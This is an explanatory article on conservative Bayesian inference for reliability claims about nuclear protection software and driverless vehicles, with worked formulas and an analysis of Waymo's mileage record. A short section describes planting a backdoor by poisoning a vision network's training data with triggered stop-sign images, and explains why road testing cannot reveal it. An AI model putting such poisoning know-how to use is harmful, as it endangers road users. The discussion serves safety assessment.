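# Conservative Bayesian reliability claims when a planted fault cannot be excluded

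## What failure-free operation can show, and what a planted fault is

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is a statistical method for making cautious claims about the reliability of safety-critical systems. It combines an operating record, usually free of failures, with a few prior beliefs that an assessor can defend, and reports the least favourable result those beliefs allow. Researchers at City University London and the consultancy Adelard developed it with nuclear protection software in mind. Later work extended it to autonomous vehicles.

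In a typical case, an assessor has to advise on whether a driverless vehicle may enter service. The vehicle has covered many millions of miles without a fatality, and its developers followed good practice. The assessor must turn this evidence into a probability of a fatal accident per mile and a degree of confidence in that figure. The assessor then learns that someone had access to the training data for the vehicle's vision system and may have altered it so that the vehicle misbehaves under one condition of that person's choosing. This possibility may considerably weaken the claim that the same miles can support.

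### Demands and failure probabilities

A demand is one occasion on which the system must act correctly. For a reactor protection system, it is a request to shut the reactor down. For a vehicle, it can be a trip or, in most of the published calculations, a mile. The probability of failure per demand is abbreviated pfd, or pfm when the demand is a mile and the failure is a fatality event. The usual benchmark is the 2013 rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, which is a pfm of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.

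Probability applies to software failures even though software does not wear out and a program is either correct or incorrect from its first day to its last. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the program is fixed but its surroundings feed it inputs at random, so its errors also occur at random. A program that mishandles some input will mishandle it every time, but nobody knows beforehand which inputs those are or when they will arrive.

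The pfd is therefore the total probability, in use, of the inputs on which the system fails. The operational profile is the set of probabilities with which different inputs occur in real use. If the profile changes, the pfd can change even though the software is the same. A vehicle that errs only in snow has a higher pfm in Minneapolis than in Phoenix. Quartz (2026) reports a similar caution from analysts of the robotaxi company Waymo, whose vehicles travel only on pre-mapped urban roads, so their record supports claims only about such roads.

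Most calculations also assume that the outcomes of demands are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each demand has the same probability of failure, p, regardless of what happens on the others. The chance of n demands in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) accept this model as a workable approximation in many practical settings, but warn that it may not hold because developers typically update their vehicles during road testing.

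### Two meanings of confidence

The best-known calculation of this sort comes from the RAND Corporation. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how many miles autonomous vehicles would have to drive without a failure to demonstrate a given failure rate. Suppose the pfm is exactly p. A clean run of n miles then has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim the bound p with confidence c, one drives far enough to push that probability down to 1 − c:

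(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − c, so n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/(1 − c)) / p

For 95% confidence, the numerator is ln 20, or about 3.0. Dividing it by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives 275 million fatality-free miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover them.

The 95% in this result is classical confidence, which means that if the vehicle were as bad as the bound or worse, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not give a probability that the vehicle is good. Kalra and Paddock make this point in a footnote, explaining that once the data are in, the true rate either lies within the stated range or does not.

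Bayesian confidence is the probability that the vehicle is good, given the record. To calculate it, the assessor needs a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what he or she believes about the pfm before seeing the record. Bayes' theorem reweights each possible value of the pfm by how probable the record would be if that value were true, to give the posterior.

Classical confidence can differ widely from the probability that a design is good. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 vehicle designs never cause a fatality, the other 900 have a pfm of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and each design drives 275 million miles. All 100 good designs will have no fatalities, and neither will about 45 of the bad ones (5% of 900). A design with no fatalities therefore has a probability of about 100/145, or 69%, of being good. If 900 of the designs had been good and 100 bad, the probability would be about 900/905, or above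 99%. Classical confidence is 95% in both cases because it doesn't depend on the proportion of good designs.

People often read a classical figure as if it were a Bayesian one, and the two can be close enough to encourage this. By the classical formula, 99% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻³ takes 4,603 failure-free demands. A Bayesian who starts from a uniform prior, with every pfd between 0 and 1 equally likely, needs 4,602. Zhao and colleagues likewise find a difference of one mile when they compare a uniform prior with the RAND result. But hardly anyone holds a uniform prior about a vehicle, since that would mean believing, before the first test, that the vehicle is as likely as not to cause a fatality on more than half the miles it drives.

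### Why testing alone runs out

The number of clean demands grows in inverse proportion to the bound, as the formula gives it for some bounds that engineers have actually wanted:

| Bound on failure probability | Clean demands, 95% | Clean demands, 99% | Where the bound comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | Protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear plant, as accepted |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 | The same software, original requirement |
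| 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 275 million | 422 million | US human drivers, fatalities per mile |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | Some civil aircraft equipment, per hour |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 30 billion | 46 billion | A likely target for autonomous vehicles, fatality events per mile |

Operating data can show how often common events happen. An independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. That is about 64 crashes, enough to estimate a rate. But over the same distance, a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would cause about half a fatality on average, and more likely than not would cause none.

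The distance needed to demonstrate parity with human drivers is now within reach, though it looked hopeless when the RAND report came out. Waymo reports over 270 million miles of fully autonomous driving in five metropolitan areas through the end of June 2026. The 275-million-mile calculation would apply to a record of that length only if it contained no fatality and the vehicle had stayed essentially the same throughout. The miles also came from vehicles already on public roads, whereas Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could demonstrate before release. Demonstrating a pfm of 10⁻¹⁰, a stricter target than parity, would take their fleet of 100 cars nearly 1,400 years.

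Testing also takes the fewest miles when no failures occur. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to estimate, to within 20%, a fatality rate close to that of human drivers.

The aviation industry faced this difficulty long before the car industry. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so one copy on test would run for over a million years, on average, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, on average, to produce a single failure.

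They also considered whether a developer could do better by fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement, which is called reliability growth modelling. They fitted such a model to data from an earlier experiment, in which the first program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to under 0.001 over six recorded stages of bug removal. By extrapolation, the program would reach the required level after 23 bugs were removed, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

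Their one encouraging result is for systems that seldom have to act. If a test takes a tenth of a second and real demands come once a day, the expected test time for the same target falls to 1.3 years. This doesn't help with flight control software, which handles ten or more inputs a second. It helps much more with reactor protection systems, which is one reason statistical testing became established in the nuclear industry first.

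Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after considering a wider range of arguments. They found that each kind of argument then available, including testing, reliability growth models, redundant design and good engineering practice, ran into limits as requirements tightened. Combining them supported a stronger claim, but it still fell short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude.

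In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective written some twenty years after the original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny having set a fixed limit, which readers have typically taken to be a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and it changes over time. For example, cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment is sound and whether the check that separates right answers from wrong ones can be trusted.

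### Prior evidence and the origin of CBI

If testing cannot support the whole claim, other evidence has to support part of it. Assessors usually have plenty of other evidence, such as the quality of the development process, the results of static analysis, and perhaps a formal proof about some critical part. This evidence supports a probability of fault-freeness, which means having no design fault that could cause the failure in question. Littlewood and Strigini observe that it does not bear directly on any particular failure rate, since good practice aims at having no bugs at all. Some papers call fault-freeness "perfection", and a fault-free system has a pfd of zero.

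Bayes' theorem is the natural way to combine such evidence with a test record, but it requires a complete prior, which few experts can supply. An assessor may be able to defend "80% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻³" but nothing more precise. The usual remedy is to choose a mathematically convenient distribution that fits this statement. Zhao and colleagues object that this adds unjustified assumptions. These would hardly matter after thousands of observed failures, because the data would outweigh the prior, but with no failures the result can depend heavily on the distribution chosen.

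The software-based primary protection system planned for England's Sizewell B reactor was required to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴ or better. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes a licensing dispute in the early 1990s in which the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant then showed that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because there was a simpler hardware backup system for which a stronger claim could be made. The regulators accepted 10⁻³ on qualitative evidence, and extensive statistical testing supported it after the reactor was licensed.

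During the dispute some participants seem to have reasoned that they were fairly confident of 10⁻⁴, so that 10⁻³ was cautious enough to treat as simply true. Bishop and colleagues asked whether this kind of argument can ever be valid. They supposed an expert who will state only one belief, namely confidence 1 − x that the pfd is no higher than y. Infinitely many priors fit that belief. The worst of them for the expected pfd puts probability 1 − x on a pfd of exactly y and the remaining x on a pfd of 1, a system that fails every time. The expected pfd is then

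(1 − x) · y + x · 1 = x + y − xy

An expert who is 99% sure of 10⁻⁵ has x = 0.01 and y = 0.00001, and the formula gives about 0.01. This is ten times worse than the 10⁻³ that the informal argument would have supported. Nearly all of the 0.01 comes from the 1% of doubt.

This was the first step towards CBI: take the few beliefs the expert will vouch for, find the worst-case prior that fits them, and report what follows from it. Without operating experience, the result is very pessimistic. Failure-free operation makes it much less so, because a system that fails on every demand cannot survive the first one, and each further demand without failure rules out, or makes less likely, some other way the expert's doubt could prove justified. The later CBI theorems work out how much a given number of failure-free demands improves the result.

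### Accidental and planted faults

Everything so far concerns accidental faults, which are design faults that nobody intended. A planted fault is one that somebody put in deliberately and that has no effect until a particular input or condition, its trigger, activates it. A planted fault in a learned component, one that gets its behaviour from training on data, is commonly called a backdoor.

A neural network that reads road signs from a camera may misread some stop signs in low winter sun because its training photographs happened to include few such examples. This is an accidental fault. A planted fault could arise if someone with access to the training data added a few hundred photographs of stop signs with a small yellow square in one corner, all labelled as speed-limit signs. The trained network would read ordinary stop signs correctly, but when a stop sign had the yellow square, known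 as the trigger, the network would report a speed limit and the vehicle would drive on.

A vehicle on a long road test meets low sun about as often as it will in later service, because low sun depends on the season and the hour. But a yellow square appears on a stop sign only when somebody sticks one there, and a person who wants the vehicle to pass its assessment will wait until the test is over to do so.

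Until the planted fault activates, a vehicle with it produces the same clean record as a vehicle with no fault. Additional failure-free miles are evidence against accidental faults, but they provide no way to distinguish these two vehicles.

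## Calculating a conservative claim when no fault is planted

When every possible fault is accidental, an assessor can make a conservative claim in four steps:

1. Choose the quantity to claim, for example the confidence that the pfd is below a certain bound.
2. State the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, and no others.
3. Find the worst-case prior, meaning the prior distribution that fits these beliefs and gives the least favourable value of the chosen quantity.
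4. Update that prior on the operating record, using Bayes' theorem, and report the result.

In practice the assessor does the last two steps together, because "least favourable" refers to the result after the update. A prior that gives a poor result before testing may give a very good one afterwards. Bishop and colleagues found the worst-case prior for the expected pfd, which is the probability of failure on the next demand. That prior stops being the worst after a single success, because it includes a system that always fails, which the success rules out. For an expert who is 99% sure that the pfd is below 0.0005, the worst-case expected pfd falls from 0.0105 before any operation to 0.000573 after fifty failure-free demands.

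The expected pfd is convenient when an engineer analyzing a larger plant needs a single number. Published work on vehicles mostly concerns confidence in a bound on the pfm and the probability of completing a given amount of future operation without a failure instead.

### Confidence in a bound

Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for two numbers. The engineering goal, ε, is the pfm that the developer aimed for. The prior confidence, θ, is the probability that the vehicle has achieved that goal, judged before road testing from evidence such as simulation and verification of a simple backup system. In their main example, ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, one hundredth of the pfm of human drivers.

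Suppose the vehicle then drives n miles without a fatality, and the assessor wants to claim that its pfm is at most p, a weaker bound than ε. A vehicle with a pfm of x produces this record with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. Let G be the sum of these probabilities over all values of x up to p, each weighted by the prior probability of x, and let B be the same sum over values above p. By Bayes' theorem, the confidence in the bound is G / (G + B).

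The worst-case prior makes G as small and B as large as the stated beliefs allow. The probability θ must lie at or below ε. It adds least to G at ε itself, since within that range a vehicle at ε is the least likely to drive n miles without a fatality. About the remaining 1 − θ the assessor has said only that it lies above ε. Any part of it between ε and p would add to G, so all of it goes above p. It adds most to B just above p, where an unacceptable vehicle has its best chance of a clean record. The least favourable confidence is therefore

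θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this equal to the required confidence c and solving for n gives

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε) / (1 − p)] ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

For parity with human drivers, p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and p − ε is 1.079 × 10⁻⁸. At 95% confidence with θ = 0.9, the fraction inside the logarithm is (0.95 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.9), or 2.11. Its logarithm is 0.747, so the required distance is 69 million miles. With θ = 0.1, the fraction is 171, its logarithm is 5.14, and the distance is 476 million miles.

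The classical calculation gave 275 million miles for the same bound, so the conservative method can ask for less testing as well as more. The two methods agree when θ is about 0.49. The advantage of a strong prior disappears, however, as the bound approaches the goal:

| Bound on pfm | Classical, 95% | CBI, θ = 0.9 | CBI, θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ (human drivers) | 275 million | 69 million | 476 million |
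| 1.09 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.7 billion | 762 million | 5.2 billion |
| 2.18 × 10⁻¹⁰ (twice ε) | 13.7 billion | 6.9 billion | 47 billion |
| 1.31 × 10⁻¹⁰ (1.2 times ε) | 22.9 billion | 34 billion | 236 billion |
| 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ (ε) | 27.5 billion | no distance is enough | no distance is enough |

At p = ε the formula gives a confidence of θ however large n is, because the good vehicle and the bad one then have practically the same pfm and chance of a clean record. Below ε the confidence drops to zero. The assessor's belief that the pfm is probably no higher than ε is compatible with a prior that puts no probability below ε, and Bayes' theorem cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. To claim a bound below ε, the assessor needs a further belief about that range, such as some probability of fault-freeness. With ε = 0 the formula can support any positive bound, given enough miles.

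A high θ shortens the road test but makes the claim depend more on the evidence for θ. If θ is already 0.95, the formula gives zero as the number of miles needed for 95% confidence, and the claim rests entirely on that evidence. Someone who doubts the evidence will get little reassurance from the road test.

The required distances are much shorter for vehicles with modest targets. Zhao and colleagues consider industrial and agricultural vehicles in restricted areas, with a goal of 10⁻⁴ and a claimed bound of 10⁻³. With θ = 0.9, the formula gives about 830 failure-free miles, compared with 2,995 under the classical method.

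### After a fatality

A single fatality changes the worst-case prior as well as the record. A vehicle with a pfm of x produces one fatality at a given point in n miles with probability x(1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹. For an acceptable vehicle, this probability is now smallest at the lowest pfm the assessor considers possible, because a vehicle that almost never kills anyone is very unlikely to produce a fatality. The worst-case prior therefore moves the probability θ from ε down to that lowest value. Zhao and colleagues set it at 10⁻¹⁵, reasoning that catastrophic hardware failures, such as a tyre or engine failing on a motorway, would remain even if the control system were perfect.

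A single fatality greatly increases the mileage needed. For a bound of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence, with θ = 0.9, they calculate that a vehicle with one fatality needs 3.88 billion miles. A vehicle with none would need about 186 million by the failure-free formula. With a uniform prior, a vehicle with one fatality would need 1.15 billion miles. They list 243 million for the classical method, but that is the distance over which a vehicle whose true pfm is 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ could expect to show that it is safer than human drivers, which is easier to show.

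Another example assumes 43 fatalities and a bound of 8.72 × 10⁻⁹, which is 20% below the rate for human drivers. CBI requires 78.9 billion miles to support this claim, while the uniform prior requires 6.4 billion.

They imagine a company that has just reached its target when a fatality occurs. The company blames bad luck and asks the regulator to let it keep testing. For parity with human drivers and θ = 0.9, the total distance required rises from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars would need nearly 70 years to drive the extra miles.

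Much of this increase comes from setting the lowest possible pfm at 10⁻¹⁵. If the assessor could justify 10⁻¹¹ instead, the total would be about 710 million miles. The failure-free formula doesn't include this lowest value, so an assessor may give it little thought until the first fatality, when it begins to have a large effect on the total.

### Surviving future demands

A regulator deciding whether to let a fleet operate for another year may care less about the pfm than about whether anyone will be killed in that time. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, derived a conservative answer to this kind of question. The assessor states only a probability of fault-freeness, which is θ with ε = 0. The system has handled n demands without failure, and the claim is about R, the probability that it will handle m more, also without failure.

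With probability θ the system has no relevant fault and will never fail. With probability 1 − θ it has some unknown pfd above zero. This pfd could follow any distribution, but the worst case is provably always a single value. Suppose two groups of faulty systems have the same overall chance of getting through the past record. The systems in one group all have the same pfd, while those in the other vary. In the varied group, the worst systems tend to fail early, so the survivors are less likely to fail in the future, on average, than survivors from the uniform group.

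If x is the pfd of a faulty system, then

R = [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ⁿ]

The assessor must find the x that makes R smallest. It lies between the extremes, where a faulty system could easily have survived the past but probably will not survive the future. If x is close to 1, a faulty system would have failed already, so a system with a clean record is almost certainly fault-free. If x is close to 0, a faulty system will probably survive the future too. Differentiation shows that at the minimum R also equals (1 + m/n)(1 − x)ᵐ, and equating this with the original expression for R gives x.

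Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, use an example with θ = 0.9 and a future five times as long as the past. The worst x is the one for which (1 − x)ⁿ is about 0.690, so a faulty system had a 69% chance of producing the record. Its chance of surviving the future is 0.690⁵, or 0.157, and its chance of surviving both is 0.108. Then

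R = (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.108) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.690) = 0.911 / 0.969 = 0.94

After 70 million failure-free miles, the assessor can be 94% confident that the next 350 million will also be failure-free. The worst-case faulty vehicle has a pfm of about 5.3 × 10⁻⁹, roughly half the human rate. To be 95% confident over the same 350 million miles, the assessor would need θ = 0.92.

Only the ratio of future to past affects the result, apart from θ. The following values come from the same formula:

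| Future length ÷ past length | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.9 | θ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| 1 | 82.8% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 65.2% | 94.0% | 99.4% |
| No limit | 50% | 90% | 99% |

When the future is as long as the past, the minimum is 2√θ / (1 + √θ). R never falls below θ, however far ahead the assessor looks. A growing fleet reaches any given mileage sooner than one of constant size.

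The last row of the table shows why a probability of fault-freeness is useful for systems with long lives. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a system that must handle 10,000 demands over its lifetime. To be 90% sure that it will have no accident, an assessor would have to show that its pfd is at most 10⁻⁵ or justify a 90% probability of fault-freeness.

Few people would assign a high probability of fault-freeness to a complete driving system that relies on machine learning. Bishop and colleagues suggest two ways around this problem. A safety monitor, such as one that brakes when the vehicle approaches an obstacle too fast, might be simple enough to verify thoroughly, at least in a mine or a factory. Otherwise, θ can be the probability that the pfd is below some very small value, provided that a system at that value would almost certainly survive the whole period. A vehicle with a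 pfm of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ has about a 96% chance of completing 350 million miles without a fatality, so treating it as fault-free overstates that chance by about four percentage points.

A failure of the kind in question reduces R to zero, because it proves that the system has a fault and the assessor has stated no belief about how bad a faulty system might be. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this result because the operator of a supposedly fault-free product would normally withdraw it after such a failure and look for the cause. This is reasonable for a protection system or a new vehicle in its first months, but not for a very large fleet, because a vehicle with an acceptable but non-zero pfm will eventually have a fatality. If the target pfm is 10⁻⁸, a vehicle that exactly meets it has about a 10% chance of at least one fatality in its first 10 million miles, and about a 50% chance in its first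 70 million.

### More detailed beliefs

So far the assessor has given one probability for one range of pfds. An assessor with more evidence might be able to divide the possible pfds into several ranges and give a probability for each. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, found the worst-case probability of surviving m future demands for any number of such ranges. Earlier CBI papers mostly solved special cases, each with its own method of proof.

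When the record contains no failures, there is one most damaging pfd, x*. The worst-case prior puts the probability in each range as close to x* as the range allows. That point is the upper end of a range below x*, the lower end of a range above x*, and x* itself in the range that contains it. The value of x* satisfies the condition already derived, R = (1 + m/n)(1 − x*)ᵐ, and a computer can find it in a few iterations. Strigini and Povyakalo's result is the special case with one probability at a pfd of zero and a single range above it.

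When the record includes failures, the prior also moves probability away from a particular value. The assessor must then specify at least three ranges, because with only two, any failure makes the worst-case probability of survival zero, no matter how many successes accompany it.

Salako and Muhammad compared the method with a uniform prior. Suppose the assessor wants a 99.01% probability that the system will handle the next 46 demands. A uniform prior requires 4,602 demands without a failure. The authors then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges: pfds up to 10⁻⁶, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. With the rest of the prior free to vary, the requirement rose to 46,861. They repeated the calculation for records with failures, counting all demands including the failed ones:

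| Failures in the record | Demands needed, uniform prior | Demands needed, CBI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 5 | 27,734 | 147,800 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

The uniform prior gives 99.99% of its probability to pfds above 10⁻⁴, but it spreads that probability up to 1, so a few thousand clean demands eliminate almost all of it. In the failure-free case, the worst-case prior puts the same 99.99% at about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. A system with that pfd has a 98.9% chance of handling 46 demands, which is just short of the requirement. It takes a long test to make such a system improbable.

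This tenfold difference shows how much the 4,602 figure depends on the shape of the uniform prior within the three ranges, which is the part an assessor would find hardest to defend. Being conservative would not generally make a tenfold difference, because this comparison starts from a uniform prior, which hardly any assessor holds.

Strigini and Povyakalo similarly argue that a prior is not conservative if it gives probability θ to fault-freeness and spreads the rest uniformly over possible failure probabilities, even though it implies that a faulty system would fail on half of all demands on average. If θ is 0.5 and the system handles 1,000 demands without a failure, this prior gives a 99.95% probability of surviving the next 1,000, whereas the worst case is 82.8%.

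### Using the wrong worst-case prior

Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case prior for one claim may not be the worst case for another, and that any error from reusing it is on the optimistic side. By definition, the correct worst-case prior gives the least favourable result for its own claim, so any other prior that fits the same beliefs gives a result that is equally or more favourable.

The error can be large. For a goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, θ = 0.1 and a record of 275 million fatality-free miles, the prior that is worst for the expected pfm puts the other 90% of the probability at about 7.7 × 10⁻⁹, which is below the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. An assessor who used this prior to claim parity with human drivers would get a confidence of 100%, because it gives no probability to rates worse than the human one. The correct worst-case confidence is 68%.

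The error in the other direction is smaller in this example. The prior that is worst for confidence in parity gives an expected pfm of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹, while the true worst case is 4.1 × 10⁻⁹.

This mistake is especially easy to make with fault-freeness. Bishop and colleagues warned in their 2011 paper that a prior that is conservative for one measure is generally not conservative for another. Earlier in the same paper, however, they used the prior that is worst for the expected pfd to calculate a "conservative" probability of fault-freeness. That probability rises towards 1 as failure-free demands accumulate.

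In the true worst case, failure-free operation hardly raises the probability that a system is fault-free. Suppose an expert is 50% sure that a system is fault-free and 99% sure that its pfd is below 0.0005. The 49% difference could all belong to systems whose faults are too rare to show up in any feasible test. Failure-free operation can then eliminate only the remaining 1%, so the probability of fault-freeness can rise no higher than 0.5/0.99, or 50.5%. Salako and Muhammad's general solution leads to the same limit when the future period becomes very long. They describe the conservatism of CBI as "relative, not absolute", because it depends on the claim, the beliefs, the statistical model and the record.

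An assessor therefore has to do a separate calculation for each reported quantity. The probability of surviving the next 350 million miles and the confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁸ may rest on the same beliefs and the same miles already driven, but each needs its own worst-case prior.

### Applying the formulas to Waymo's record

Waymo had recorded 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, with 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. According to Waymo (2026), the total at the end of March was just over 220 million, so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter.

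Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. By these figures, Waymo had 95% fewer such crashes, or 55 fewer, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This implies about 58 crashes for human drivers and about three for Waymo. The totals do not show whether anyone died in those three, so an assessor cannot assume that the record is free of fatalities.

Confidence in a claim of parity on fatalities depends heavily on whether any fatalities occurred. If there were none, the failure-free formula gives a confidence of 99.4% with θ = 0.9 and 67% with θ = 0.1. With one fatality and θ = 0.9, the confidence falls to about 0.002% if the lowest possible pfm is 10⁻¹⁵, or about 14% if it is 10⁻¹¹.

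The sensible choice among these values depends on what counts as a failure. Waymo compares crashes regardless of fault. In Phoenix on 16 November 2026, an oncoming car hit a stationary robotaxi in a crash that left one person with life-threatening injuries (The Machine Record, *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*). Local reports identified that person as the driver of the oncoming car, and police said that speed may have been a factor. A death in such a crash would count as a fatality event, as it would for human drivers. Even a perfect vehicle cannot prevent every such crash, so a lowest possible pfm of 10⁻¹⁵ is much too low for a count that includes them.

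The formula for surviving future demands needs a narrower definition of failure, because fault-freeness concerns only failures that a design fault could cause. The newsletter Understanding AI examined 45 of the fleet's most serious crashes when the fleet had driven 96 million miles. The crash most clearly the company's fault was a mechanical failure in which a wheel came off. An assessor of the driving software could exclude that crash and the Phoenix one, and use the formula if no fatality or serious injury remained. The formula does not apply if serious crashes are counted regardless of fault, because about three have already happened.

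For these more common events, ordinary statistics are enough. Three serious crashes in 271 million miles give a classical 95% upper limit of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, roughly a seventh of the human rate implied by the company's comparison. Airbag-deployment crashes are even more frequent. The published reduction of 82%, or 357 crashes, implies that the fleet had about 78 such crashes, enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of about 11%.

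All these calculations assume the vehicle stays the same, although developers keep upgrading it. If an assessor counted only one quarter of driving, about 50 million miles, and it contained no fatality, confidence in parity would rise from 90% to 94% with θ = 0.9, and from 10% to 16% with θ = 0.1.

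## Justifying prior confidence that the system is free of faults

The formulas take θ as an input, so an assessor has to justify it with other evidence. The system's own operating record is not enough, because in the worst case it hardly raises θ. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, showed that the record can raise confidence more if the assessor also assumes that the possible pfds of a faulty system follow a single-peaked curve from a standard family. If an assessor is initially 90% sure that the system is free of faults and sees a 5% chance that its pfd exceeds 0.001, 10,000 failure-free demands raise the 90% to 99.3% with this assumption and to 94.7% without it. But they concede that a regulator might reasonably reject the assumption.

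### Verification and good process

It can be easier to believe that a system has no faults than that it has a very small failure rate. Someone who claims a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour seems to accept that the system has faults, and must then show that they almost never cause a failure. A claim of fault-freeness can instead rest on the design being simple enough for its developers to have got it right.

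The best evidence that a system is free of faults is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a safety argument that combined a proof with statistical testing. In one fairly plausible example, adding the proof cut the remaining doubt to a third. But if the specification is wrong, the check used in testing to tell right answers from wrong ones is probably wrong too, so the two kinds of evidence can fail together. Littlewood and Wright even found cases in which a successful proof lowered overall confidence. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, adds that a "formally verified" chip design may still contain faults from the requirements or from the software tools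 used to program the chip.

Good process alone is weaker evidence. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) mention, but do not advocate, an argument they have come across that there is a 90% chance that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴ because the developers followed the strictest level of the safety standard IEC 61508. A standard prescribes what developers must do, but we can learn how often that works only from the resulting products.

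### Safety monitors and learned components

The braking monitor that Bishop and colleagues suggest for factories and mines could detect obstacles by lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A high θ is plausible because developers can specify exactly what the monitor must do and verifiers can check every case. θ would still never be 1, because people may misunderstand a hazard or make a mistake in the verification. Bishop and colleagues would not claim a high θ for monitors in cars on public roads, because dangerous situations there can be too complex for simple detection, and a car that brakes very readily may take unacceptably long to deliver its passengers.

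A large learned component is much less likely to be free of faults. Nobody can state precisely which patterns of pixels show a stop sign, so developers train a network instead of writing rules. Verifiers therefore have no complete specification to prove the network against, and it very likely makes some errors on unusual images. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) accordingly treats fault-freeness as unachievable for driving software and sets a lower limit above zero on its pfm.

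A monitor that is probably fault-free is useful even if the main system has faults. Zhao and colleagues describe a result by Bev Littlewood and John Rushby for protection systems with two channels, either of which can shut the plant down. If the main channel has a pfd of A and the backup is fault-free with probability θ, the pfd of the pair is at most A(1 − θ). With A = 10⁻⁴ and θ = 0.9, this bound is 10⁻⁵. The result assumes that a faulty backup fails whenever the main channel does, so the assessor need not show that the channels fail independently. For a vehicle, the bound would cover only accidents that the monitor could prevent by itself.

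### The record of earlier systems

Suppliers often argue that they have built similar systems before and that none has failed. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues turn this argument into a calculation in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (2018). They assume that an unknown proportion, f, of the products of a development process are fault-free, and that the new system is a random draw from those products. The value of θ is then the mean of the assessor's probability distribution for f.

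Suppose that k earlier products have each handled n demands without a failure. Each of them is either fault-free or faulty but good enough to get through n demands. If s is the proportion of the process's products that are faulty but good enough, the probability of k clean records is

(f + s)ᵏ

Clean records are therefore evidence that f + s is high, but they cannot show how much of the sum is f. An assessor who states only one belief about f and one about s can even become less confident in f after seeing clean records. In one example, a 5% doubt that f reaches 0.9 grows to 5.7% after ten products with clean records. The worst-case prior in that example includes a process in which slightly under 90% of products are fault-free and all the faulty ones pass. No other process in the prior makes the clean records as likely.

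To get a useful result, the assessor needs a second belief about f and a firm upper limit on s. Zhao and colleagues imagine the licensee of a nuclear plant negotiating with a regulator. The licensee believes there is a 5% chance that f is below 0.9 and a 5% chance that it is between 0.9 and 0.99. The licensee is 95% sure that s is at least 0.009 and certain that it is below 0.0095. The 5% chance that f is below 0.9 falls only to 2.1% after ten clean products, but to 0.05% after fifty.

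The same beliefs, with a separate worst-case prior for θ, imply a θ of at least 0.936 before anyone looks at the record and about 0.99 after fifty clean products. Much of this confidence comes from the licensee's initial 90% belief that at least 99% of the products are fault-free.

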